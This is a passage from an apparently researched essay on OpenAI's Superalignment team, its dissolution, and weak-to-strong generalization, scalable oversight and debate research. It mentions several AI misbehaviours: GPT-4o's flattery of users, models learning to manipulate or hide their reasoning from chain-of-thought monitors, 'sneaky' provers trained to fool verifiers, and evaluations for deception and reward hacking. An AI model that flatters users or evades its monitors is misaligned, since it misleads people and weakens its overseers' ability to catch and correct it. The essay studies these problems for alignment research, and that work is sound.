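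Aschenbrenner and Izmailov were the next of the paper's authors to leave, in April 2024. OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner disputed that description, saying he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with outside researchers for feedback. Saunders had left earlier in the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April because he had lost confidence that its leaders would handle highly capable AI responsibly.

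Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday, 14 May 2024, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's research director, succeeded him as chief scientist. Leike resigned within hours. Kahn dated Leike's resignation to the Friday of that week, but Hetzner had already reported it on Wednesday morning, quoting a post from Tuesday that read "I resigned". The confusion probably arose because Leike waited until Friday, 17 May, to give his reasons. CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* reported that he had resigned earlier in the week and made his criticism on Friday.

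Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In his view, safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was finding it harder and harder to do its research. He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

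Sutskever's farewell was much warmer. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work. He said he was leaving for a personally meaningful project. In October 2025, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman that he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company, according to CTech. But he also described a breakdown of trust inside OpenAI, so his farewell probably didn't fully reflect his view of the company.

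By Friday, OpenAI had decided to disband the team. It told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them within the company. Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that some had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

More people left over the summer. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of AGI and that only about 16 of them remained by late August. His count covered a wider group than the 25 people OpenAI reassigned in May, so the two figures are not directly comparable. It is also one former employee's estimate, although Goldman could name eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated, and said people were "sort of individually giving up". He could not speak for all of them, but he suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly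 close to AGI and unprepared for it. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

### A dispute about priorities

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a joint post. They thanked him and agreed that the company had to keep raising the standard of its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. For the future, they emphasised "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step", along with security. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus on testing the models it was developing and put less effort into theoretical approaches to making later, more powerful models safe.

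The founding paper on weak-to-strong generalization consists mostly of measurements, so "theoretical" is not a good description of the research. The work of Leike's team differed from the course Altman and Brockman described in which models it was for. Testing is most informative when people can tell good behaviour from bad, as they mostly could with the models of 2024, but the Superalignment team was preparing for models whose work people could no longer judge.

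How much a company should spend on that preparation depends partly on how soon such models will arrive. OpenAI's leaders had reasons to favour the near term. Training new models was enormously expensive and, as Hetzner pointed out, investors expected steady results that kept OpenAI ahead of rivals such as Google. Some prominent researchers also thought the long-term danger was overhyped. Goldman mentioned Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who argued that AGI was still decades away. If they were right, research on supervising superhuman models could have waited. Leike, by contrast, wrote that the field was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious" about what AGI would mean.

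Neither side of this exchange said that weak-to-strong generalization had failed. Burns and colleagues had concluded from the founding paper's poor results in reward modelling that the problem needed more research, though someone at OpenAI could have cited the same results as evidence of failure. McGrew and Murati did not publicly explain the refusals of extra compute, so doubts about the results may have played some part. But the documented complaints are about compute, priorities and trust in the company's leadership, so the dissolution is weak evidence about whether the method works.

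There was also a case for the reorganisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported OpenAI's position that it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm "rather than keep them cloistered". A separate team can find it difficult to influence how the rest of a company trains its models, and researchers who work alongside the people doing the training may find it easier. But their time and compute then depend on managers with other goals. Holmes granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. For research with no immediate use in a product, low priority seems a more serious worry than isolation, especially as the team had struggled to get compute even when it had its own leaders to ask for it.

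### The paper's twelve authors

Twelve people wrote the founding paper. At least seven of them had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever and Jeffrey Wu.

Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, gained the most from these departures. Two weeks after he resigned, Leike joined it to lead a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, much the same programme he had run at OpenAI. Burns and Kirchner also joined Anthropic and took part in its later research on supervising models with weak labels or no labels.

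The group behind the paper had begun to disperse while the Superalignment team still existed. According to Izmailov's biography for the February 2024 talk he gave with Burns, he had already moved from the team to work on reasoning at OpenAI, a subject in which the company had a strong commercial interest. After leaving OpenAI in April, he too worked at Anthropic and became a professor at New York University.

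Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By the time of CTech's report on his testimony, the company had raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, so he no longer depended on OpenAI for compute. The company is secretive, and it is unclear whether it works on weak-to-strong generalization. Aschenbrenner left alignment research. He published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays on the approach of superintelligence, in June 2024 and then started an investment firm of the same name.

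The other five authors, Bowen Baker, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar, were not on Goldman's August 2024 list of departures, which was not meant to be complete. At least three of them were still publishing safety research from OpenAI the following year. Baker and Gao co-wrote a March 2025 paper on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and Joglekar led a December 2025 paper on training models to confess when they have broken their instructions.

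## May 2024 to 2026: what OpenAI did with the question after the team closed

In the summer of 2024, after closing the Superalignment team, OpenAI published two more papers by the team's members. Both deal with a supervisor judging a model more capable than itself, and both share authors with the founding paper on weak-to-strong generalization. But the researchers were trying to make the supervisor's job easier, not to find out how much a student could learn from a bad supervisor. OpenAI does not appear to have published a follow-up to the weak-to-strong experiments themselves.

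### CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT writes. It reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, then writes a critique that quotes passages from the answer and explains what is wrong with each. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues credited the work to the "superalignment scalable oversight team" in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

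A critic model is meant to help people catch mistakes they would otherwise miss, but the people who judge its critiques during training can miss mistakes too. A contractor may be unable to verify an obscure claim in a critique, or may not notice that the critique missed a serious bug. McAleese and colleagues got around this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and explain each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

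The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one problem a good critique should mention. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF on these rankings. A search procedure then generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and chose one based on its reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage the critique flagged. A larger bonus produced critiques that caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms.

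For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write a critique. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own errors. The 63% figure is probably the better guide to practical use, although that test included only errors that a contractor had already caught.

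CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone. OpenAI reported in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, and that the company was starting to build similar critics into its labelling process.

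McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. In 24% of the cases where the critic flagged a problem, people who reviewed the answer alongside the critique agreed that it deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated such answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. Some of that difference may be because the critic chose which answers to recheck, but choosing them well is also useful.

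The researchers did not test whether training on critic-assisted labels would produce a better assistant, because the experiment was too expensive. They assumed it would, but noted that it might not, because critics could remove some human biases from the labels while adding consistent biases of their own. The original weak-to-strong experiments make this a serious worry, because the student models filtered out random errors but learned predictable ones. More accurate labels could therefore still make training worse if the remaining errors were all biased in the same direction.

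### Prover-verifier games

The other paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), began with a side effect of rewarding a GPT-4-family model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. The model's accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues used the term *legibility* for the quality that the solutions had lost.

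Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover receives one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role an incorrect solution that does so. Each round starts with a new verifier, which learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. In the version that worked best, the reward for a solution $z$ was

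$$R(z) = \begin{cases} V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z) > 0 \text{ and } z \text{ fits the role} \\ -V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z) > 0 \text{ and } z \text{ does not fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $V'(z)$ is the verifier's score for the solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution fits the role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or incorrect and the prover is sneaky. A helpful prover therefore loses most for convincing but incorrect solutions, and it loses a point for any solution less convincing than average. The sneaky prover's purpose is to produce more convincing incorrect solutions for training the next verifier.

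Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained for accuracy alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues called a *legibility tax*. The verifiers also became harder to fool. When the researchers trained new sneaky provers for up to 8,000 steps to attack them, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted every attack after the initial round. A verifier with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4.

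The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. With equal compute, the prover did well at maths, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier stopped improving. Kirchner and colleagues, citing the founding paper, suspected that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out poor tuning as the cause. The failure at the widest compute gap is more worrying for supervising superhuman models.

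The researchers were surprised that solutions written to be easy for a small model to check were also easier for people to check. This is the paper's most useful result, but it comes from one fairly easy set of problems. The evidence that people found sneaky solutions increasingly hard to catch came from a pilot study that the researchers thought might be flawed.

The setup looks much like a weak-to-strong experiment, in that a small model stands in for a human and researchers can widen or narrow the capability gap. The main difference is how the researchers used the correct answers.

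| Work | Supervisor | What training improves | Role of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Small model | The student, using the supervisor's labels | Training the supervisor and measuring the result, but hidden from the student |
| CriticGPT | Human contractor | The help the supervisor gets | Planted bugs guide the critic's training |
| Prover-verifier games | Small model | The verifier, and the clarity of what it checks | Used to train both models throughout |

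Both papers are work on scalable oversight, and their researchers described them that way. Kirchner and colleagues came closest to the weak-to-strong question when they discussed subjects for which nobody has the correct answers. Citing the founding paper again, they hoped that a model trained to be legible on subjects with known answers would stay legible on these, but they did not test this.

### Responsibility for alignment after the team

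Ten days after the dissolution, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman and three other directors. Its job was to make recommendations to the board, not to do research, and its first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) is therefore misleading when it describes the committee as a new team with the same charge as the old one.

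OpenAI left the research to other teams. Johannes Heidecke became head of safety systems in 2024, and his work included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI also had a separate Alignment team. Arb Research's 2025 review of the whole field listed both teams but found "No named successor to Superalignment" and no public alignment agenda apart from the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

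Their point about a successor still seems right, although OpenAI's Alignment team covers some of the same ground. In *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, a job advertisement online in June 2026, OpenAI said the team's purpose was to ensure that increasingly capable systems follow human intent and stay controllable and safe. It added that the team's priorities change with the evidence, the risks and the organization's needs. The Superalignment team, by contrast, had a single goal and a four-year deadline.

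OpenAI reorganized its safety work again in July 2026. Heidecke left, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Preparedness had a different job from the Superalignment team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported that OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times and OpenAI largely agree on how OpenAI divided the work but disagree about whether a team still exists.

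### A public agenda, without weak-to-strong experiments

Early in 2025, OpenAI set out its principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*. One was to seek methods that become more effective as models become more capable, with AI-written critiques given as a past example and scalable oversight as a continuing focus. OpenAI was also exploring the idea of keeping a "favorable balance" between the strength of the training signal, such as a reward model, and that of the model being trained. This is close to the weak-to-strong problem, but it aims to prevent a wide gap between supervisor and student. Arb Research's finding that OpenAI had no public alignment agenda was therefore a little harsh even in 2025, although the document did not list research problems or milestones.

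In December 2025, OpenAI started a blog for alignment research that was too early or too narrow for a full paper. Its first post, *Hello World*, emphasized AI capable of improving itself. In *Announcing*, a forum post about the launch, a member of the Alignment team wrote that they had found more safety research at OpenAI than they expected when they joined, but that much of it had no suitable place to be published. OpenAI's publications are therefore an incomplete record of its research.

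The fullest statement came in September 2026 in *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki called generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. He meant that a model has to act on the values it learned in training even in situations unlike any it has met, whether or not it believes people are watching. The weak-to-strong question is narrower, since it concerns learning from partly wrong labels. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had no satisfactory theory of generalization and probably would not get one soon without help from more powerful AI. He thought that, for now, being able to check whether alignment methods had worked was arguably more important than the methods themselves.

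OpenAI's "primary bet" for such checks is chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. If training grades only the outcome and not the thinking, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there, and a monitor can look for one. Baker and Gao's March 2025 paper is part of this work.

OpenAI's other recent work also concentrates on finding misbehaviour. *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke failures. One set of tests measures how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. In November 2026, the nonprofit Transluce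 agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The term "weak-to-strong generalization" does not appear in the 2025 principles, in Pachocki's essay, or in the titles of the nine posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026. Those posts range from protections for teenagers to a system for stopping AI workloads. OpenAI may still have run unpublished experiments, and a technical paper could use the setup under another name.

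### A change of method or a dropped question

There is a reasonable case for the change. The founding experiments did worst on reward modelling, the task most like OpenAI's actual training, and no remedy worked on every task. Reasoning models then gave researchers chains of thought to inspect, which the base models of 2023 had not. Better measurement would also help researchers judge a student model when they have no correct labels to test it on, a problem the founding paper left open. Even a successful weak-to-strong method would need such a check before anyone could rely on it.

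OpenAI also found new kinds of failure when its staff tried out a model built for long tasks, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). Existing tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. Experiments in which small models label yes-or-no questions would probably not have revealed them.

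But tests and monitors do not supply a training signal for work that people cannot judge. They can show that something went wrong if someone or something recognises it, but developers still have to train the model to do better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued in response to the July report that developers are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch each new symptom, and that learning from failures works if it leads them to the underlying problem.

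GPT-4o's flattery of users shows how flawed human judgments can cause trouble well before models are superhuman. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a hurried and angry forum post, traced the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If that is right, the model learned a systematic bias in its supervisors' labels, much as Leike had warned in 2023. OpenAI noticed and withdrew the update, which is a point in favour of learning from deployment. This worked because people can recognise flattery when they see enough of it, so it may not work for subtle flaws in work they do not understand.

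Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He explained that models' reasoning was increasingly blending into messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, that models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that they could do more without writing their reasoning down. He hoped to improve the method and combine it with monitoring of a network's internal activity, but he did not think any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

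OpenAI kept the goal that weak-to-strong generalization was meant to serve, which was to build an aligned AI system that could help solve the remaining alignment problems. It had set out this goal in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), and in 2026 Pachocki listed building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, among the company's top priorities. The Superalignment team had expected such a system to be superhuman in some respects from the start, so training it with weaker supervisors has become a more pressing problem. Scalable oversight may be enough, but OpenAI has not publicly shown that it is, or explained why it stopped publishing on weak-to-strong generalization.

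When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, it said that companies like itself were uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a great deal of compute. By that reasoning, OpenAI should run large weak-to-strong experiments itself, and handing the question to outside researchers would only partly replace its own work.

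## 2024 and 2025: replications and new methods outside OpenAI

Outside researchers began studying weak-to-strong generalization before OpenAI closed its team and continued afterwards. They could use the code OpenAI had released but not the GPT-4 family, so they worked with smaller models that anyone can download. Researchers usually give a model's size in *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. In the main language experiments below, students had between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were 2 to 35 times larger than their supervisors. OpenAI's family spanned a ten-million-fold range of compute, which is a difference of about 3,000 times in parameters if compute grows with the square of model size, a common rule of thumb.

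### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets: the 22 NLP datasets from the founding paper, a second version of one of them, and two additional datasets. On four of these, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, which left no gap to measure. The student beat its supervisor on each of the other 21.

The team scored its models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" item above a randomly chosen "no" item. It decided when to stop training by testing the student on held-out weak labels, which a real supervisor could also do. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models or on using correct answers to decide when to stop.

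Most attempts to strengthen the effect failed. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training set, and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. The new student should do at least as well as the first even if it only imitated those labels perfectly, and it might do better. Two rounds of this produced no consistent gain. EleutherAI pointed out that after many rounds a student might settle on the answers most natural to it, even if they were unrelated to the task.

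The team also tried three changes to the loss. One penalised the student for being unsure, and another trained it only on questions it was still unsure about, but neither was convincingly better than ordinary training. The third was the founding paper's confidence loss, which EleutherAI called the log-confidence loss. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which would happen only about 1% of the time if each method were equally likely to win on each dataset. Tests that also accounted for the size of the differences gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the method must have lost by more on the other five datasets than it typically gained on the 16.

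A small effect is roughly what one would expect from OpenAI's original results. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall among OpenAI's, assuming that GPT-4 had about two trillion parameters. The confidence loss had also made little difference in that range in OpenAI's experiments.

In its last group of experiments, EleutherAI used probes on the internal activity of Llama 3 8B. It tried the probes' predictions as final answers and as replacement labels for the student. It also tried removing the 10% of examples where the probes disagreed most with the weak labels. These methods did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training, despite occasional successes on single datasets.

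EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That is plausible for an 8-billion-parameter model answering yes-or-no questions, but it probably does not hold for much larger students, because the confidence loss greatly improved GPT-4. EleutherAI warned that its negative results might not carry over. It also concluded that developers relying on weak labels would still need some trustworthy answers to check the results, because methods that help on one task can hurt on another.

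### Image classifiers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, adapted the confidence loss for image classifiers. They worked at the University of Sydney and at Noah's Ark Lab, which belongs to the Chinese company Huawei. The original loss gives the student's own answer a weight that is the same for every example. Guo and colleagues replaced it with a weight that varies from image to image:

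$$\beta(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}(x))\big)}{\exp\big(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}(x))\big) + \exp\big(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}_w(x))\big)}$$

Here $\hat{f}(x)$ is the student's top category for the image and $\hat{f}_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The formula was meant to rely on the student more when it is confident, but as printed it does the opposite. The weight on the student's answer simplifies to $p_w/(p_s+p_w)$, where $p_s$ is the probability the student gives to its own top category and $p_w$ the probability it gives to the supervisor's. If the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the supervisor's answer, "dog", 0.05, the weight on the student's answer is only about 0.05, so the student learns almost entirely from a supervisor it confidently disagrees with. If the experiments used this formula, the gains need a different explanation from the one Guo and colleagues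 gave.

In many of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the student learned from both correct labels and the supervisor's predictions. It did slightly better than with correct labels alone, by 0.33 percentage points on ImageNet and by up to about two points on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. They concluded that weak supervision can surpass training on the full dataset. The result is useful for building image classifiers, but it has little bearing on tasks for which nobody has the correct labels.

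They also trained some students only on the supervisor's predictions, which is closer to the first weak-to-strong experiments. The table shows four of these pairings, with PGRs calculated from the published accuracies.

| Images (supervisor → student) | Supervisor | Student, plain imitation | Student, adaptive loss | Student, correct labels | PGR, adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32×4) | 72.4% | 77.9% | 78.5% | 79.9% | 81% |
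| CIFAR-100 (MobileNet-V2 → ResNet50) | 66.9% | 73.3% | 74.7% | 80.4% | 58% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50 → ViT-B) | 80.4% | 82.3% | 82.5% | 83.5% | 68% |
| iNaturalist, plants and animals (→ ViT-B) | 67.4% | 71.6% | 72.0% | 75.3% | 58% |

Plain imitation of the supervisor produced most of the gain in every case. The adaptive loss was at most 0.3 points better than the original confidence loss in these pairings.

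The ViT-B results are more relevant because that student was pretrained on unlabeled images, much like the DINO models in the original paper. The CIFAR-100 students seem to have started from scratch, so they would have had no prior knowledge to elicit. If their supervisors were trained on the same images, as is usual in distillation, the weak labels would also have been more accurate than the supervisors' test scores suggest.

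### Mathematical reasoning

Burns and colleagues had wanted the method tried on tasks in which the model writes its own answer. Yang, Ma and Liu did this with mathematics problems in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024). They were from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Generative AI Research Lab. Their student was Llama 2 70B, and the supervisors were Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each supervisor on correct solutions to half of the problems, then used it to generate solutions to the other half for the student.

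Naive fine-tuning worked badly. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the supervisor, Gemma 2B, solved 25.2% and its student only 29.0%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the student scored 10.0%, below its supervisor's 11.6%. The confidence loss did not help because it does not suit free text.

Yang and colleagues therefore had the student help choose its own training data, in two stages. In the first, they gave the student four of the supervisor's solutions, which might be wrong, and had it attempt the remaining problems. They trained it only on problems where both models reached the same final answer, since two different models are less likely to arrive at the same wrong one.

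In the second stage, the improved student solves each problem several times. If one answer is common enough, for example in at least 60% of the attempts, the method treats it as correct. The student then trains on pairs of solutions, one with that answer and one without, and learns to prefer the first. One solution in each pair comes from the supervisor. In one example, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor's solution left out the doubling and reached 15, so the student was trained to prefer one of its own solutions, which reached 25.

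| Gemma 2B supervising Llama 2 70B | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 25.2% |
| Student, naive fine-tuning | 29.0% |
| Student, four weak solutions in the prompt | 56.5% |
| Student after the first stage | 56.0% |
| Student after the second stage | 64.5% |

Prompting alone achieved most of the improvement. With four better-chosen examples, it reached 64.1%, almost as high as the full method, although good examples are hard to find without correct answers. Burns and colleagues had also found prompting competitive for their largest students. The result shows that naive fine-tuning can badly understate a student's knowledge, but it is weaker evidence for the two-stage training.

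The supervisor's mistakes were useful in the second stage. With Llama 2 7B as supervisor, training on the pairs raised accuracy from 62.6% to 66.2%. Accuracy did not improve when both solutions in each pair came from the student.

On MATH, the second stage raised the score with Gemma 2B from 14.2% to 16.0% using one training algorithm but lowered it to 11.6% using another. On the two hardest of the five difficulty levels, students beat the strong ceiling, which would be a PGR above 1. But so few models solved these problems that the comparison probably depends on a handful of answers.

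Yang and colleagues also tried the newer Llama 3 70B. Prompting already brought out most of its ability on GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuning added little or made it worse. They switched to OlympicArena, a much harder set released after the model, which reduces the risk that the model had seen the answers in pretraining. The supervisor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, solved 37 of the 313 test questions. The student solved 39 after naive fine-tuning and 49 with the two-stage method. This is encouraging, but the gain over naive fine-tuning is only ten questions.

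### Debate before weak-to-strong training

The methods so far leave the supervisor as it is. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tried to improve the supervisor's labels first. This was one of the combinations of weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight that Leike had hoped to see. The three researchers worked at Tongyi Lab, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, and used the company's Qwen 7B to supervise Qwen 14B.

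In a method from Lang and colleagues, two copies of the strong model debate whether a proposed answer is correct. One argues for the answer, the other argues against it, and the first then replies. The weak model is trained on correct labels and sees the debate transcript with each question. The researchers trained four weak models this way, each on a different version of the debates, and averaged their predictions to label new questions. They then trained the student on these averages.

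Debate should help if lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the honest side can then expose the other's false claims. Lang and colleagues' example debate is not very reassuring. One debater falsely claims that electromagnets are too weak to lift heavy objects. The other mostly repeats that people use them for lifting, which is true but gives the judge no new reason to believe it.

| Dataset | Supervisor without debate | Student, naive | Student, with debate | Strong ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, with debate |
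|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% | 77% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% | 69% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% | 57% |
| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% | 70% |

The high PGRs are measured over gaps of only two to four percentage points, so small changes in accuracy affect them a lot. The AnthropicHH figures mean very little, because even the model trained on correct labels scored hardly above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task. This was the dataset closest to reward modelling, so the experiment does not show whether debate helps there.

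Much of the improvement came from averaging four supervisors. With a single supervisor that read debates, the PGR rose by 5 to 9 points on the first three datasets and not at all on AnthropicHH. Four supervisors that shared the same transcripts did slightly better than one, and four with different transcripts did much better. Lang and colleagues did not report results for four supervisors without debates, so the effect of the arguments is hard to separate from the effect of averaging. They also did not report how accurate the debate-trained supervisors were, so the student may have generalized no better than before and only received better labels.

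Longer debates did not help. Accuracy fell after three turns, apparently because the debaters could not keep track of the transcript.

Lang and colleagues called their work the first demonstration of such a combination, but *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had described a similar method almost a year earlier. In that method, a weak model read debates on SciQ and labelled answers for a student.

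The small gap between the two Qwen models was partly deliberate. Lang and colleagues avoided GPT-2 as a supervisor because they considered it too weak for this kind of work, much as Ansh had. Testing debate across a wide gap therefore requires a very capable student.

### DeepMind's study of weak judges

Testing whether debate helps a weak judge is part of scalable oversight research and doesn't require training a student model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (July 2024). They had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate before four judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and generated about five million model responses.

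The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single strong model argues for an answer and the judge can question it, and with the judge answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task when they randomly assigned the consultant the right or wrong answer. They acknowledged that this was a weak test, because half of the consultants were arguing for a wrong answer with no opponent to contradict them.

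On reading tasks in which only the debaters could see the article, all the judges except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than they did alone. But every judge did better when it could read the article itself than when it relied on a debate. On tasks without hidden information, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over working alone (p = 0.037) and Gemini Pro 1.0 no significant one. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better alone. These results agree with the small gains Lang and colleagues obtained from a single supervisor with debates.

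Debate looked better when the strong model could choose its side, as it might in real training. It chose correctly on 84% of questions in tasks without hidden information. In consultancy, where the judge heard only the strong model, the judge tended to agree with the choice whether it was right or wrong. A strong model trained on such verdicts would learn to repeat its own mistakes. A judge who also heard an opponent noticed wrong choices much more often, but also rejected a few more right ones.

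Kenton and colleagues considered the results weakly promising. Stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate judges, but extra rounds of debate made no significant difference. None of the models had been trained for debate, and Kenton and colleagues thought the next step should be to train debaters using the judge's decisions as a reward.

Another group soon took that step with models of about 8 billion parameters and a GPT-4-level judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that debaters used more evidence from the text as training went on, while models trained as consultants became more repetitive. In later experiments with code and logic, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved on their baselines only if the judge was capable enough (*When does debate help a weak judge?*). In one successful pairing, Claude Opus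 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, a much smaller gap than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

### Training on easy questions

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), by Hase, Bansal and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, focuses on easy-to-hard generalization, in which the model trains only on questions people can label correctly. Burns and colleagues had tried this as a side experiment.

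Most of their results come from Llama 2 70B on science, trivia and mathematics questions. They defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps. These measures agreed only loosely with each other. For each one, they trained the model on easy questions with correct answers and tested it on hard ones. Their main measure was the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

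$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

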